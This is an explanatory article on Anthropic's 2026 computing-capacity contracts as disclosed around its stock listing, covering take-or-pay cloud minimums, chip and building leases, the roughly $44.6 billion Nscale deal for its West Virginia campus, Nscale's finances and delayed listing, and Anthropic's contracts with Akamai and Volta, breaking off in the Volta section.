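# Anthropic's 2026 compute commitments, the Nscale deal and the stock market listing

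## How an AI company buys computing power

Anthropic, an American company based in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them. It rents most of the computers that the models run on. By November 2026 it had taken on about $900 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public that same month, and it disclosed the total in the documents that US law required before the sale. One of the contracts that drew the most attention was with Nscale, a young British company that rents out AI chips, for capacity in West Virginia.

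### What the machines do

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses whose fees depend on how much they use. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Customers pay for both the tokens their software sends to Claude and the tokens Claude returns.

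Each of those tokens takes a great deal of arithmetic. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, and to produce one more token a computer has to run the text so far through a large share of them. Training, the process that sets the numbers in the first place, repeats similar arithmetic over trillions of tokens, with a small correction to the numbers after each batch. Ordinary processors are far too slow for either job. Both run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work and able to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called GPUs, Google designs one called the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Anthropic uses all of them, with its own software to decide which job goes to which chip, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported. (Later filings superseded the sum in that headline.)

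Training and research seem to account for most of Anthropic's computing costs. Kahn put the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026. Working from the same prospectus, Zinner (2026) put all computing and infrastructure at 55% of the half-year's $16.3 billion of revenue, or about $9 billion, in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Most of the difference is presumably the cost of making new models. Kahn also gave a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but this is more than Zinner's total for all computing and infrastructure, so it probably includes other research costs.

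Accelerators sit in racks of dozens, and the racks need a building and fast networks between them. They also need a cooling system, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. With its share of the surrounding equipment, a modern accelerator draws about as much power as an electric kettle, day and night. One megawatt (MW) runs hundreds of accelerators, and one gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW, runs hundreds of thousands.

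The industry counts capacity in megawatts rather than chips because a TPU and an Nvidia GPU do different amounts of work, and next year's version of either will do more. Power is comparable from one site to another, and it is the hardest thing for a site's owner to change. A tenant can swap old chips for new ones, but a bigger grid connection may take years. The measure is still rough, because a megawatt of new chips does more computing than a megawatt of old ones. Companies also differ in what they count. Some quote all the electricity a site can draw, and others only the "critical IT" load, which is the part that reaches the computers. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, used the IT load when it added up five of Anthropic's sites, and a total that included cooling would have been higher.

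### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. They rent out storage, databases and ordinary computing to a wide range of customers, and the profits from their other businesses let them pay for new data centres directly or borrow cheaply to build them. They are awkward suppliers for Anthropic because all three sell AI products that compete with Claude, own Anthropic shares and are Anthropic's customers. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

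Neoclouds, such as Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave, are newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators. They have no large advertising or retail business to fund them, so they usually sign up a customer and then borrow against that customer's promised payments to buy the chips. This leaves each side more exposed to the other. Losing one customer can leave a neocloud unable to repay its loan, and the customer runs the risk that the neocloud can't raise the money.

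SpaceX, another of Anthropic's suppliers, belongs in neither group. It trains its Grok models in data centres and rents some of their capacity to outsiders, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

### Four kinds of contract

Anthropic has used four kinds of contract, and they put the risk in quite different places.

| Contract | Who owns the chips | Who borrows | Who bears the cost of idle machines |
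| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud service with a minimum spend | The cloud company | The cloud company | The customer, up to the minimum |
| Lease of chips | A company set up for the purpose | That same company | The customer, for the length of the lease |
| Lease of a building with power | The tenant, or a firm that leases chips to the tenant | The developer's project company | The tenant, who owes rent on an empty hall |
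| Short-term rental | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier, as soon as the rental ends |

Under a cloud service contract with a minimum spend, the cloud company buys, houses and runs the chips, and bills the customer for use. The customer makes a take-or-pay commitment, which is a promise to spend at least a fixed sum over the term whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, a hypothetical customer that promised $10 billion over five years but used only $7 billion of service would owe the other $3 billion. Anthropic's minimums with Amazon, Google and Microsoft apply "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Zinner. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for any shortfall, subject to some adjustments. It can end any of the three companies' contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it can also drop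 parts of the Microsoft contract where Microsoft never delivered the capacity.

The cloud company still carries some risk. Sean (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company has to build first and is paid only as it hands over each block of capacity. It is also left with ageing chips when the contract ends. Zinner notes that a right to payment does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money when payment is due.

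Some cloud contracts have much weaker minimum commitments. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial fixed period. The full-term value of such a contract is therefore a maximum, and adding it to take-or-pay minimums would overstate committed spending. Anthropic could also lose the capacity on the same notice.

When an AI company leases chips, it rents the machines separately from the service of running them. In one lease that Epoch AI traced in detail, a special-purpose vehicle borrows from investment funds and banks to buy racks of Google's TPUs, then leases them to Anthropic for five years. A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to own one set of assets and lease them out. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt. The lenders release their money in stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt stays roughly in line with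 the equipment that secures it. Anthropic gets the chips without paying the purchase price, but it owes the rent whether or not the racks are in use.

The lenders worry that Anthropic might stop paying. Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google, has taken on much of that risk. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds would go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom would cover what they were still owed, up to a limit. Junior lenders have no such guarantee and would be repaid last, so they receive a higher interest rate. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing. A supplier with a long record backs a customer with a short one because the supplier gains when more of its chips go into use. The guarantee protects senior lenders against a default, but it does not help Anthropic if demand falls and the racks stand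 idle.

Leased chips need a building with power, which is also leased. A developer provides the site, grid connection, permits and construction management. A project company borrows the money for construction, owns the finished data centre and leases it to a tenant, who supplies the chips. At the five sites Epoch AI describes, the tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Rent starts only when the building is delivered, so if it is late, the developer and its lenders lose income and Anthropic goes without the capacity.

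Leases on data centre buildings run longer than leases on chips. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the initial term is ten years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease at a Kentucky campus belonging to the same developer, TeraWulf. If chip leases last five years, a tenant with a twenty-year building lease has to fill the building with perhaps four successive sets of machines. The tenant risks paying for space it no longer wants long after the present chips are obsolete. Anthropic has nonetheless chosen to do more of this. Under the name Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in dedicated data centres that partners build and run for it.

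Short-term rental is the simplest arrangement and the most expensive. When demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has secured through multi-year contracts, it rents more for a short period from whoever has machines to spare. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company wrote that such capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Part of the premium presumably compensates the supplier for risk, since it will soon have to find another customer. The rest reflects scarcity and would shrink if accelerators became plentiful.

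### Why the contracts come before the capacity

AI companies commonly sign contracts for computing power one to three years before the machines are ready. The Kentucky lease, which TeraWulf disclosed in July, schedules delivery across 2027 and 2028. Anthropic has signed even further ahead for some of its TPU capacity, which is due between 2028 and 2031.

Much of the delay comes from preparing the site. According to Epoch AI, a powered site is worth more than an empty field because it already has a large power connection, completed grid connection work, permits, electrical equipment and a construction team. Few developers have all of these. Chips take less time to obtain, and in the lease that Epoch AI studied, the racks arrive in stages over a little more than a year.

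The other cause is financial. A project company can rarely borrow to build a data centre until a tenant has signed, because the rent will repay the loan. At the five Fluidstack sites, the developers raised their debt before construction began, against rent that would not be due until the buildings were finished. A customer that waited until the capacity existed would therefore often find that nobody had built it, or that a competitor had signed for it first.

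At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. According to EconoTimes, he said that with too little capacity Anthropic would lose customers to competitors, and with too much it might not earn enough to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim, since the percentile depends on the accuracy of the company's own forecast, and Amodei had reason to sound prudent.

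Anthropic has committed to paying for computing capacity, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn found in the prospectus. Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with minimum spends, a take-or-pay arrangement in which Anthropic is the seller. The mismatch works in Anthropic's favour while sales are growing. Computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Zinner, following the prospectus, attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity already under contract. If revenue fell, the same fixed costs would take up a larger share of it.

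### The prospectus and its dates

Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from Anthropic's prospectus. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, on a form called the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator. The prospectus is the main part of that statement, in which the company describes its business, accounts, large obligations and the risks to anyone who buys the shares. It is a sales document, but investors can sue the company if it misleads them, so it is better evidence than a press release. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

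Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, which lets SEC staff review a company's papers before the public sees them. The public filing followed on 26 October. It was a preliminary prospectus, incomplete and open to change, and Anthropic had left the totals in its table of contractual commitments blank. Journalists calculated their own totals, and two articles that Fortune published that day gave very different figures.

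Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), along with its third-quarter results. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total slightly. Anthropic (2026) announced when it priced the shares that the registration took effect on 18 November. Nobody could legally buy the shares before then. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

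## The Nscale deal: terms, site and supplier

On 25 August 2026, Anthropic and Nscale signed four agreements for computing capacity in West Virginia. The public learned of them the next day, when Aker, a Norwegian investment company whose second-largest holding is Nscale, issued a regulatory notice about a contract worth roughly $45 billion. Reuters named Anthropic as the customer, citing one person familiar with the matter. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* therefore treated the contract as certain and the customer as unconfirmed.

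The companies' own filings have since settled that point. Nscale described the Anthropic agreements in the prospectus it filed on 18 September for its own planned share sale. Anthropic's prospectus followed in October and disclosed extensive obligations to Nscale, according to Resvoll's *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (2026). Nscale's filing also gave a more exact value for the four agreements, under which Anthropic could pay up to about $44.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). The actual amount depends on how much capacity Nscale delivers and how reliably it keeps the service running.

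| Term | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Anthropic | An unnamed source in August, then both companies' prospectuses |
| Value | Up to about $44.6 billion | Nscale's prospectus; Aker's notice had about $45 billion |
| Length | Six years | Press reports |
| Capacity | About 460 MW | Press reports |
| Chips | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Press reports, and Nscale's published plans for the site |
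| Start | Late 2027 to the first half of 2028 | Nscale's plans for the site as a whole |

### What a megawatt costs

Dividing the value of the contract by its length and its capacity gives a unit price:

- $44.6 billion ÷ 6 years ≈ $7.43 billion a year
- $7.43 billion a year ÷ 460 MW ≈ $16.2 million per MW a year

So Anthropic has agreed to pay about $16 million a year for each megawatt, if Nscale delivers everything on the agreed terms.

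Nscale sells finished computing capacity, so the price covers the accelerators, the network between them, the building, the cooling and the operating staff. It presumably also covers electricity, since Nscale plans to generate power on the campus. Electricity would be a small part of the bill. Using one megawatt continuously for a year consumes 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700,000 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. Chips account for most of the cost, at $47 billion of the roughly $71 billion that planning documents give for the full campus and its power plant, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

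If one megawatt runs 350 accelerators, which is only a plausible round number, Anthropic would pay about $46,000 a year for each, or a little over $5 an hour. It would owe that for every hour of the six years, even when it had no work for the accelerator.

The 460 MW figure is the least certain number in the calculation. If it is the critical IT load, the price does not change. If it is all the electricity the building can draw, and only 80% of that reaches the computers, the price rises to about $20 million per MW of IT load. The six-year term is less of a problem than it seems because, under one of the agreements, the term for each block of capacity starts only when Anthropic accepts that block. The last block would finish later than the first, but Anthropic would pay for each one for the same length of time.

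Nscale's costs give some idea of whether $16 million is generous. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion more to build the Anthropic campus. At $7.43 billion a year, Anthropic's payments would take about four of the six years to cover that sum, before interest and running costs. If Nscale borrowed all of it at 8% and repaid the principal in six equal yearly parts, interest would come to about $8.4 billion, leaving about $6 billion over the whole term for electricity, staff, repairs and profit. Nscale would still own the building, the power plant and the ageing chips. On these assumptions the contract makes money, but a long delay or a rise in construction costs could use up the margin.

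### The Monarch campus

The capacity is to come from the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, on the western edge of West Virginia. American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp) unveiled the plans in January 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*. AIPCorp's main selling point was electricity. The campus is to have a state-certified microgrid, a local power system with its own generators that can run independently of the public grid. A developer that generates its own power can skip much of the wait for a grid connection, but it has to pay for a power station as well as a data centre.

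On 17 March, Nscale announced that it was buying AIPCorp. The two companies already shared an investor, 8090 Industries, which was one of AIPCorp's two sponsors, according to Nscale (2026). Eight days earlier, Nscale had announced a $2 billion funding round led by Aker and 8090 Industries, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-Backed Data-Center Firm Nscale Valued at $14.6 Billion in Latest Funding Round* (2026). The shared investor makes the purchase weaker evidence that an independent buyer thought the site was worth the price, although it is not unusual for an investor to combine two of its holdings.

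On the day of the purchase, Nscale (2026) also announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1.35 GW of computing capacity at Monarch. A letter of intent sets out a planned agreement and usually leaves both companies free to withdraw. Peck reports in *Nscale, Microsoft partner on large-scale campus in West Virginia* that Microsoft's capacity was to start in phases from late 2027. Microsoft withdrew during the summer, and Anthropic replaced it as the first tenant.

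Anthropic's contract is about a third the size of the one Microsoft had considered. Nscale's project page, *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia*, lists 1.38 GW of computing capacity for the first phase. That is exactly three times Anthropic's 460 MW, so the phase probably consists of three equal blocks. Microsoft would have filled almost all of them. Anthropic has taken one, so Nscale still needs a customer for the other two.

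Nscale expects the site's initial power plant to supply 2 GW in the first half of 2028, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. The plant has to supply more than the 1.38 GW of computing because cooling also uses power and the plant needs spare generators. Nscale has also written that the site could eventually produce more than 8 GW, but that figure describes what the land and permits might allow, and no customer has ordered that capacity.

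### A two-year-old supplier

Nscale began as a spin-off from Arkon Energy, a company that mined cryptocurrency and ran renewably powered sites, according to Computer Weekly. It has used the name Nscale since May 2024. Several other neoclouds, including CoreWeave, also grew out of cryptocurrency mining, because miners already knew how to find cheap power and fill a building with processors. Nscale's board now includes Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, who both previously worked at Meta.

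Most of what outsiders know about Nscale's finances comes from its September prospectus and an amendment filed on 12 November. Rijo (2026) went through the prospectus in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, and Dina covered the amendment. The nine-month figures and the September debt figure are preliminary.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2026 | $140.6 million (six months) | $307.5 million (nine months) |
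| Net loss in 2026 | $1.02 billion (six months) | $1.69 billion (nine months) |
| Total debt | $137.4 million (end of June) | $5.5 billion (end of September) |
| Active contracts | $2.6 billion (31 August) | $6.4 billion (12 November) |
| Active and signed contracts | $103.4 billion (31 August) | $105.8 billion (12 November) |

Nscale's revenue is growing very fast from a low base. It took in more in the third quarter than in the whole first half, and its revenue for all of 2025 was only $33 million. It was still losing money on the basic service in the first half, when the direct cost of providing it was $189.6 million before depreciation of the machines, more than customers paid. At full delivery, the Anthropic contract would bring in about eleven times as much per year as Nscale was earning in the third quarter.

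Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion contract book, by Rijo's figures, which makes Microsoft's share about $43.8 billion. Only 2.5% of the book was active at the end of August, and about 6% in mid-November. Nscale has yet to deliver the rest and has yet to build the data centres for much of it. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) gives the corresponding capacity as 1.37 GW, of which Anthropic's 460 MW would be a third.

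Nscale's debt grew about fortyfold in three months. Much of the increase probably comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Nscale announced $3.36 billion of these notes on 25 September. It had already received $2.36 billion and expected the remaining $1 billion from Nvidia in mid-November.

Nvidia joined Nscale's March funding round and committed $2 billion of the convertible financing, twice what Nscale had first disclosed. After the listing, it will be the only holder of a special class of non-voting shares. Nvidia also makes the chips that Nscale buys, so some of its investment is likely to return to it as sales. Such arrangements are common in the industry and help young companies get started, but they make Nvidia's investment a less independent endorsement than money from an investor that sells nothing to Nscale.

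Nscale warned investors that Nvidia has no duty to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", according to a Bloomberg report that Dina quotes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive of 33 years, resigned on the day Nscale filed its amendment. Investors and founders told The Information, a technology news site, that they expected Nvidia to make fewer deals without him. The site named Nscale as a company that depended on Nvidia keeping up its pace of deals.

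### From contract to working chips

Nscale still has to raise the money for the Anthropic contracts. When it filed in September, it expected to need at least $30 billion and had no binding commitments for that financing. The convertible notes came a week later, but Nscale did not say whether they were for Anthropic's capacity, and even the full $3.36 billion would cover only about a ninth of the $30 billion. Its November amendment still listed a need for at least $30 billion.

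Raising a sum like that usually takes a mixture of loans and shareholders' money. Lenders want the owners to put in some of their own money, so that the owners lose first if the project goes wrong. They also want a customer who will pay, so the Anthropic contract helps Nscale borrow. But the contract may not survive unless the lenders agree, and Nscale has to settle the financing in time to meet the construction schedule.

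The power plant comes next, or at least must be built alongside the buildings. Nscale is developing the site with Caterpillar, which makes large engine-driven generators. A plant with many generators can start up in stages, so the first computers need not wait for the full 2 GW. The data centre also needs cooling equipment, transformers and a lot of skilled labour in a rural county. Nscale's prospectus lists long development timelines and access to reliable large-scale power among the general constraints on the industry.

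Nscale also depends on Nvidia to deliver the hardware. Nscale's March plans specified the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs wired closely enough to work almost as one machine. Nscale has placed orders for the Anthropic project, according to *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026). But every large AI company wants the newest Nvidia systems, and without a right to priority Nscale could end up behind bigger buyers. If the delivery were late, Nscale would have a finished building earning nothing while its loans accrued interest.

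Under one of the four agreements, Anthropic must accept each block of capacity before the service term begins and payment falls due. Customers normally test that the machines perform as promised before accepting them. This protects Anthropic from paying for racks that are installed but don't work well together, which is a real risk with new hardware at this scale.

Anthropic can terminate the contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing or to bring the project into service on time. Nscale disclosed this in its filings, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese financial news article relaying a report of 3 December. For Anthropic, the deal is therefore a conditional commitment, an obligation that can still end or that takes effect only if the supplier obtains financing, a site or approvals. It should carry less weight than Anthropic's take-or-pay minimums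 with Google or Amazon.

Nscale's protection starts once the capacity is running. It described its contracts in general as take-or-pay, which would require Anthropic to pay for the machines it had accepted as long as Nscale kept them available. Until the capacity is running, Nscale and its backers bear nearly all the financial risk. If the project collapsed in 2027, they would have spent heavily on a site without a tenant, and Anthropic would owe little or nothing.

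Anthropic would lose the capacity, though, and replacing it could be expensive. It would find out late, perhaps when the machines were already due, and would have to pay short-term prices for 460 MW elsewhere, if that much was available. The right to terminate doesn't solve this problem. It is most useful to Anthropic if accelerators have become cheap by 2028 and Nscale is behind schedule, because Anthropic could then leave or use the threat of leaving to get a lower price. Lenders will have noticed this too, which is one reason they may ask for stricter limits on termination before they commit $30 billion.

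### Doubts about Nscale and its answer

The most obvious doubt is that Nscale has never built anything close to this size. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* described the company as "a puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race", while acknowledging that it had grown quickly and had a large backlog of contracts. Customers have signed those contracts, but how much revenue they produce depends on construction that Nscale has mostly yet to finance.

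Microsoft, Nscale's other main customer, cancelled a data centre project with the company in the United Kingdom in October 2026, having also withdrawn from Monarch that year. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, suggested that the loss of the UK project might endanger the listing. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) also mentions construction obstacles in Norway, where Nscale is building a campus for Microsoft. Microsoft's reasons for leaving may have had little to do with Nscale's competence, since large buyers often change their plans, but the withdrawals show that a letter of intent gives a supplier little security.

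Investors had also become more nervous about neoclouds. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of Nscale's listed competitors, fell by 28% and 27% in the month before 20 October amid worries about their debts. Both fell heavily again in November. This is a very bad time for Nscale to need to raise more than five times the debt it had in September, although such markets can recover quickly.

Nscale's best answer is that lenders have already agreed to finance its smaller projects. Nscale (2026) announced on 31 August that it had closed about $3 billion of loans for sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina. Both loans received investment-grade ratings, meaning the rating agency thought default unlikely. They are delayed draw loans, in which the lender commits the full sum at the start and the borrower takes it in stages as work proceeds. Nscale will use them mainly for GPUs and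 supporting equipment.

This is decent evidence that Nscale can arrange a loan that cautious investors will accept, but weaker evidence that it can do so for Monarch, the Anthropic campus. The two loans together come to a tenth of what Monarch needs, and ratings on such loans usually depend heavily on the customer whose payments will repay them. Monarch's customer, Anthropic, lost money in the third quarter, and the site also needs a power plant. Anthropic's listing may help, since lenders can now see in its published accounts how much cash it has.

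Nscale's other answer was the planned share sale. Its chief executive, Josh Payne, told staff in an October memo that the listing was on schedule and that the company was aiming for a $30 billion valuation, but neither the schedule nor the valuation target held.

### The delayed listing

Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) carried the first report of a possible delay on 10 November, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. Nscale still filed its amended prospectus two days later. By 3 December, people familiar with the plans were saying that Nscale would probably list in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, but that the date could still change. As of early December 2026, Nscale has not listed in New York and remains a private company with a registration statement on file.

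Price seems to have been a large part of the problem. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to 东方财富网. That is still more than the $14.6 billion at which Nscale raised money in March, but the existing owners would have to give up much more of the company to fund the Anthropic campus. Suppose lenders required a fifth of the $30 billion for the campus, or $6 billion, to come from new shares. The new investors would own about 17% of Nscale if it was worth $30 billion before the sale, and about a quarter if it was worth $17.5 billion.

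The delay also holds up borrowing. A listed company has a wider choice of lenders because it publishes regular accounts and can issue more shares when it needs to. Nscale lacks these advantages for now, and its cash position seems to have tightened. It had earlier said its resources would last at least twelve months, but in November it told investors it would need more financing in 2027. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete.

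The Anthropic contract could still succeed, because Nscale can raise the money privately and Nvidia has an interest in seeing its newest systems installed. But if Nscale waited for a March listing to finance the project, it would have only months before the first machines were due under the original timetable, which is too late to begin serious construction. If the campus goes ahead, much of Anthropic's capacity looks more likely to arrive in mid-2028 than in late 2027.

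### Talks on a second contract

Meanwhile, Anthropic was discussing a further purchase from Nscale. Bloomberg first reported the talks on 19 October. CNBC, also relying on an unnamed person, put the new contract at about $45 billion for a 460 MW data centre on the same West Virginia site. Despite the near-identical price, Holloway (2026), in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*, was explicit that the new contract would come on top of the existing $44.6 billion deal from August. The size also fits the layout of the campus, since Anthropic would be taking the second of three equal blocks.

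Anthropic declined to comment on the talks, and neither company had announced an agreement by 20 October. Nscale's later filing makes it fairly clear that they had not signed by mid-November either. Its total of active and signed contracts rose by only $2.4 billion between 31 August and 12 November, too little to include a $45 billion deal. The report of 3 December still valued Anthropic's contract at $44.6 billion.

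A second contract would probably cost about the same per megawatt as the first and would roughly double the amount Nscale has to raise for Anthropic. The second block could save a little by sharing the power plant and some of the site works, but most of the cost is in the chips, and Nscale would have to buy a new set.

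## Other contracts with smaller cloud companies: Akamai, Volta, Lambda and CoreWeave

Nscale was one of several smaller suppliers that Anthropic turned to in 2026. Between April and September, Anthropic also made deals with CoreWeave, Volta, Lambda and Akamai, worth roughly $63 billion in total if press reports are right. All four are far smaller than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and only Akamai has published much about its terms.

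### Akamai

Akamai became known for its content delivery network, which keeps copies of customers' web pages and videos on servers in thousands of places so that they load quickly from a nearby machine. Revenue from delivery and related services fell 6% in a year, to $395.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, partly because customers got lower prices when they renewed, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026). Akamai has been moving into cloud computing to make up for the decline. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $99 million in the same quarter, but that was still less than a tenth of the company's total revenue (Akamai, 2026).

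Anthropic's commitment to Akamai grew in two steps. In its first-quarter results on 7 May, Akamai (2026) disclosed that a leading American developer of AI models, which it did not name, had committed $1.8 billion over seven years. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) cited unnamed people who identified the customer as Anthropic, which declined to comment. The contract was the largest in Akamai's history. The Next Web reported that Akamai expected its first revenue from it, about $20 million to $25 million, in the last quarter of 2026.

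On 24 September Akamai announced a contract more than six times as large, for $11.6 billion over seven years, and this time named Anthropic. It set out the terms in an 8-K, the form listed American companies file to report important events. Akamai wrote there that the agreement was "no longer immaterial in amount or significance to the Company" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*). The wording suggests that the new purchases fall under an agreement the two companies already had.

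It is less clear whether the $11.6 billion includes May's $1.8 billion. *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters report published by KSL, described the new deal as an addition to more than $2.8 billion of cloud contracts Akamai had announced earlier in the year. The timetables also suggest that the two deals are separate, since Akamai expected revenue from the May contract in 2026 but does not expect to start the new service until late 2027. If they are, Anthropic has committed about $13.4 billion to Akamai in total.

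The September contract is for central processing unit (CPU) capacity. CPUs are the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They are too slow to run Claude, but much of what Claude does for users requires them. When Claude writes and tests a program, or works through a series of web pages, an ordinary computer has to run the program and load the pages. AI companies also train their models on such tasks, which can mean running thousands of small simulated computers at once. Akamai has referred only to "accelerating CPU workload demands" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*). Akamai's heavy spending on memory fits these uses, because each simulated computer needs its own memory.

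Akamai will supply the capacity from its distributed network, as Riley (2026) reported in *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*. The many locations may matter less to Anthropic than the servers, because a nearby machine saves only a fraction of a second, which hardly anyone would notice while an agent works for several minutes. Akamai's experience running huge numbers of ordinary servers probably matters more, and so does the fact that it doesn't sell a rival to Claude. Akamai could also supply accelerators. In March, Akamai (2026) described a four-year, $200 million contract to provide another American technology company with a cluster of several thousand Nvidia GPUs.

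Akamai has to spend heavily before Anthropic pays it much. Akamai estimated that equipment for the $11.6 billion commitment would cost about $5.5 billion, more than its annual revenue. It raised its 2026 capital spending by about $1.7 billion to buy scarce components early. Separately, it authorised Jabil, an electronics manufacturer, to buy roughly another $1.7 billion of memory, which Akamai must pay for on receipt. If Akamai doesn't use that memory, it will have to pay to store or dispose of it. Service should begin in late 2027 and build up through 2028, eventually bringing in about $1.7 billion a year, according to an investor presentation described in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal ties cloud revenue* (Nordqvist, 2026). That is more than four times the annualised second-quarter revenue of Akamai's entire cloud infrastructure business.

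Anthropic's commitment depends on Akamai delivering the capacity and keeping it available. Anthropic can end part of the contract after a serious outage, under specified conditions, and the main agreement also allows termination for a serious breach that isn't fixed. Neither right would apply if Anthropic needed fewer servers than it had ordered.

Akamai also gave Anthropic a seven-year warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Anthropic can buy preferred shares that would convert into as many as 7,741,020 ordinary shares, about 5% of the company, at $111.33 each. The shares carry no votes while Anthropic holds them. Two-fifths of the warrant takes effect when Anthropic makes its first payment under a part of the contract called Project Plan 3. Another fifth takes effect with each further $3 billion that Anthropic commits, so it would have to commit $9 billion more to earn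 the full 5%.

The warrant works like a discount whose size depends on Akamai's share price. Exercising it in full would cost about $862 million. If the shares reached twice the exercise price, Anthropic would gain the same amount, or about 4% of the $20.6 billion it would have committed by then. The warrant is better evidence of how much Akamai wanted the contract than of confidence in demand for AI computing. Akamai had never before offered one to a cloud customer, and Anthropic can let it lapse if the shares do badly. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, therefore read too much into the potential stake when he told Reuters that it could be seen as a vote of confidence in that demand.

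Anthropic did not name Akamai in its prospectus, but Akamai named Anthropic in both its 8-K and its quarterly report. Cape Fear Advisors compared the filings of Anthropic and its partners and found that suppliers mostly name Anthropic when its contract is large relative to their own revenue. This contract is worth about $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39% of Akamai's revenue. Anthropic probably did not name Akamai because the contract's $11.6 billion total is only a little over 1% of Anthropic's $900 billion of obligations. The omission is no reason to doubt the contract, but nearly everything known about it comes from Akamai.

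### Volta and Bitdeer

Volta Infra Holdings launched on 4 August 2026 and the same day announced a $10 billion contract with a customer it described only as an "AI Lab". Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the customer was Anthropic and that the contract would last six years, according to Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026). Cryptopolitan reported at the time that Volta, Anthropic and Bitdeer, which controls the site, had all declined to confirm this.

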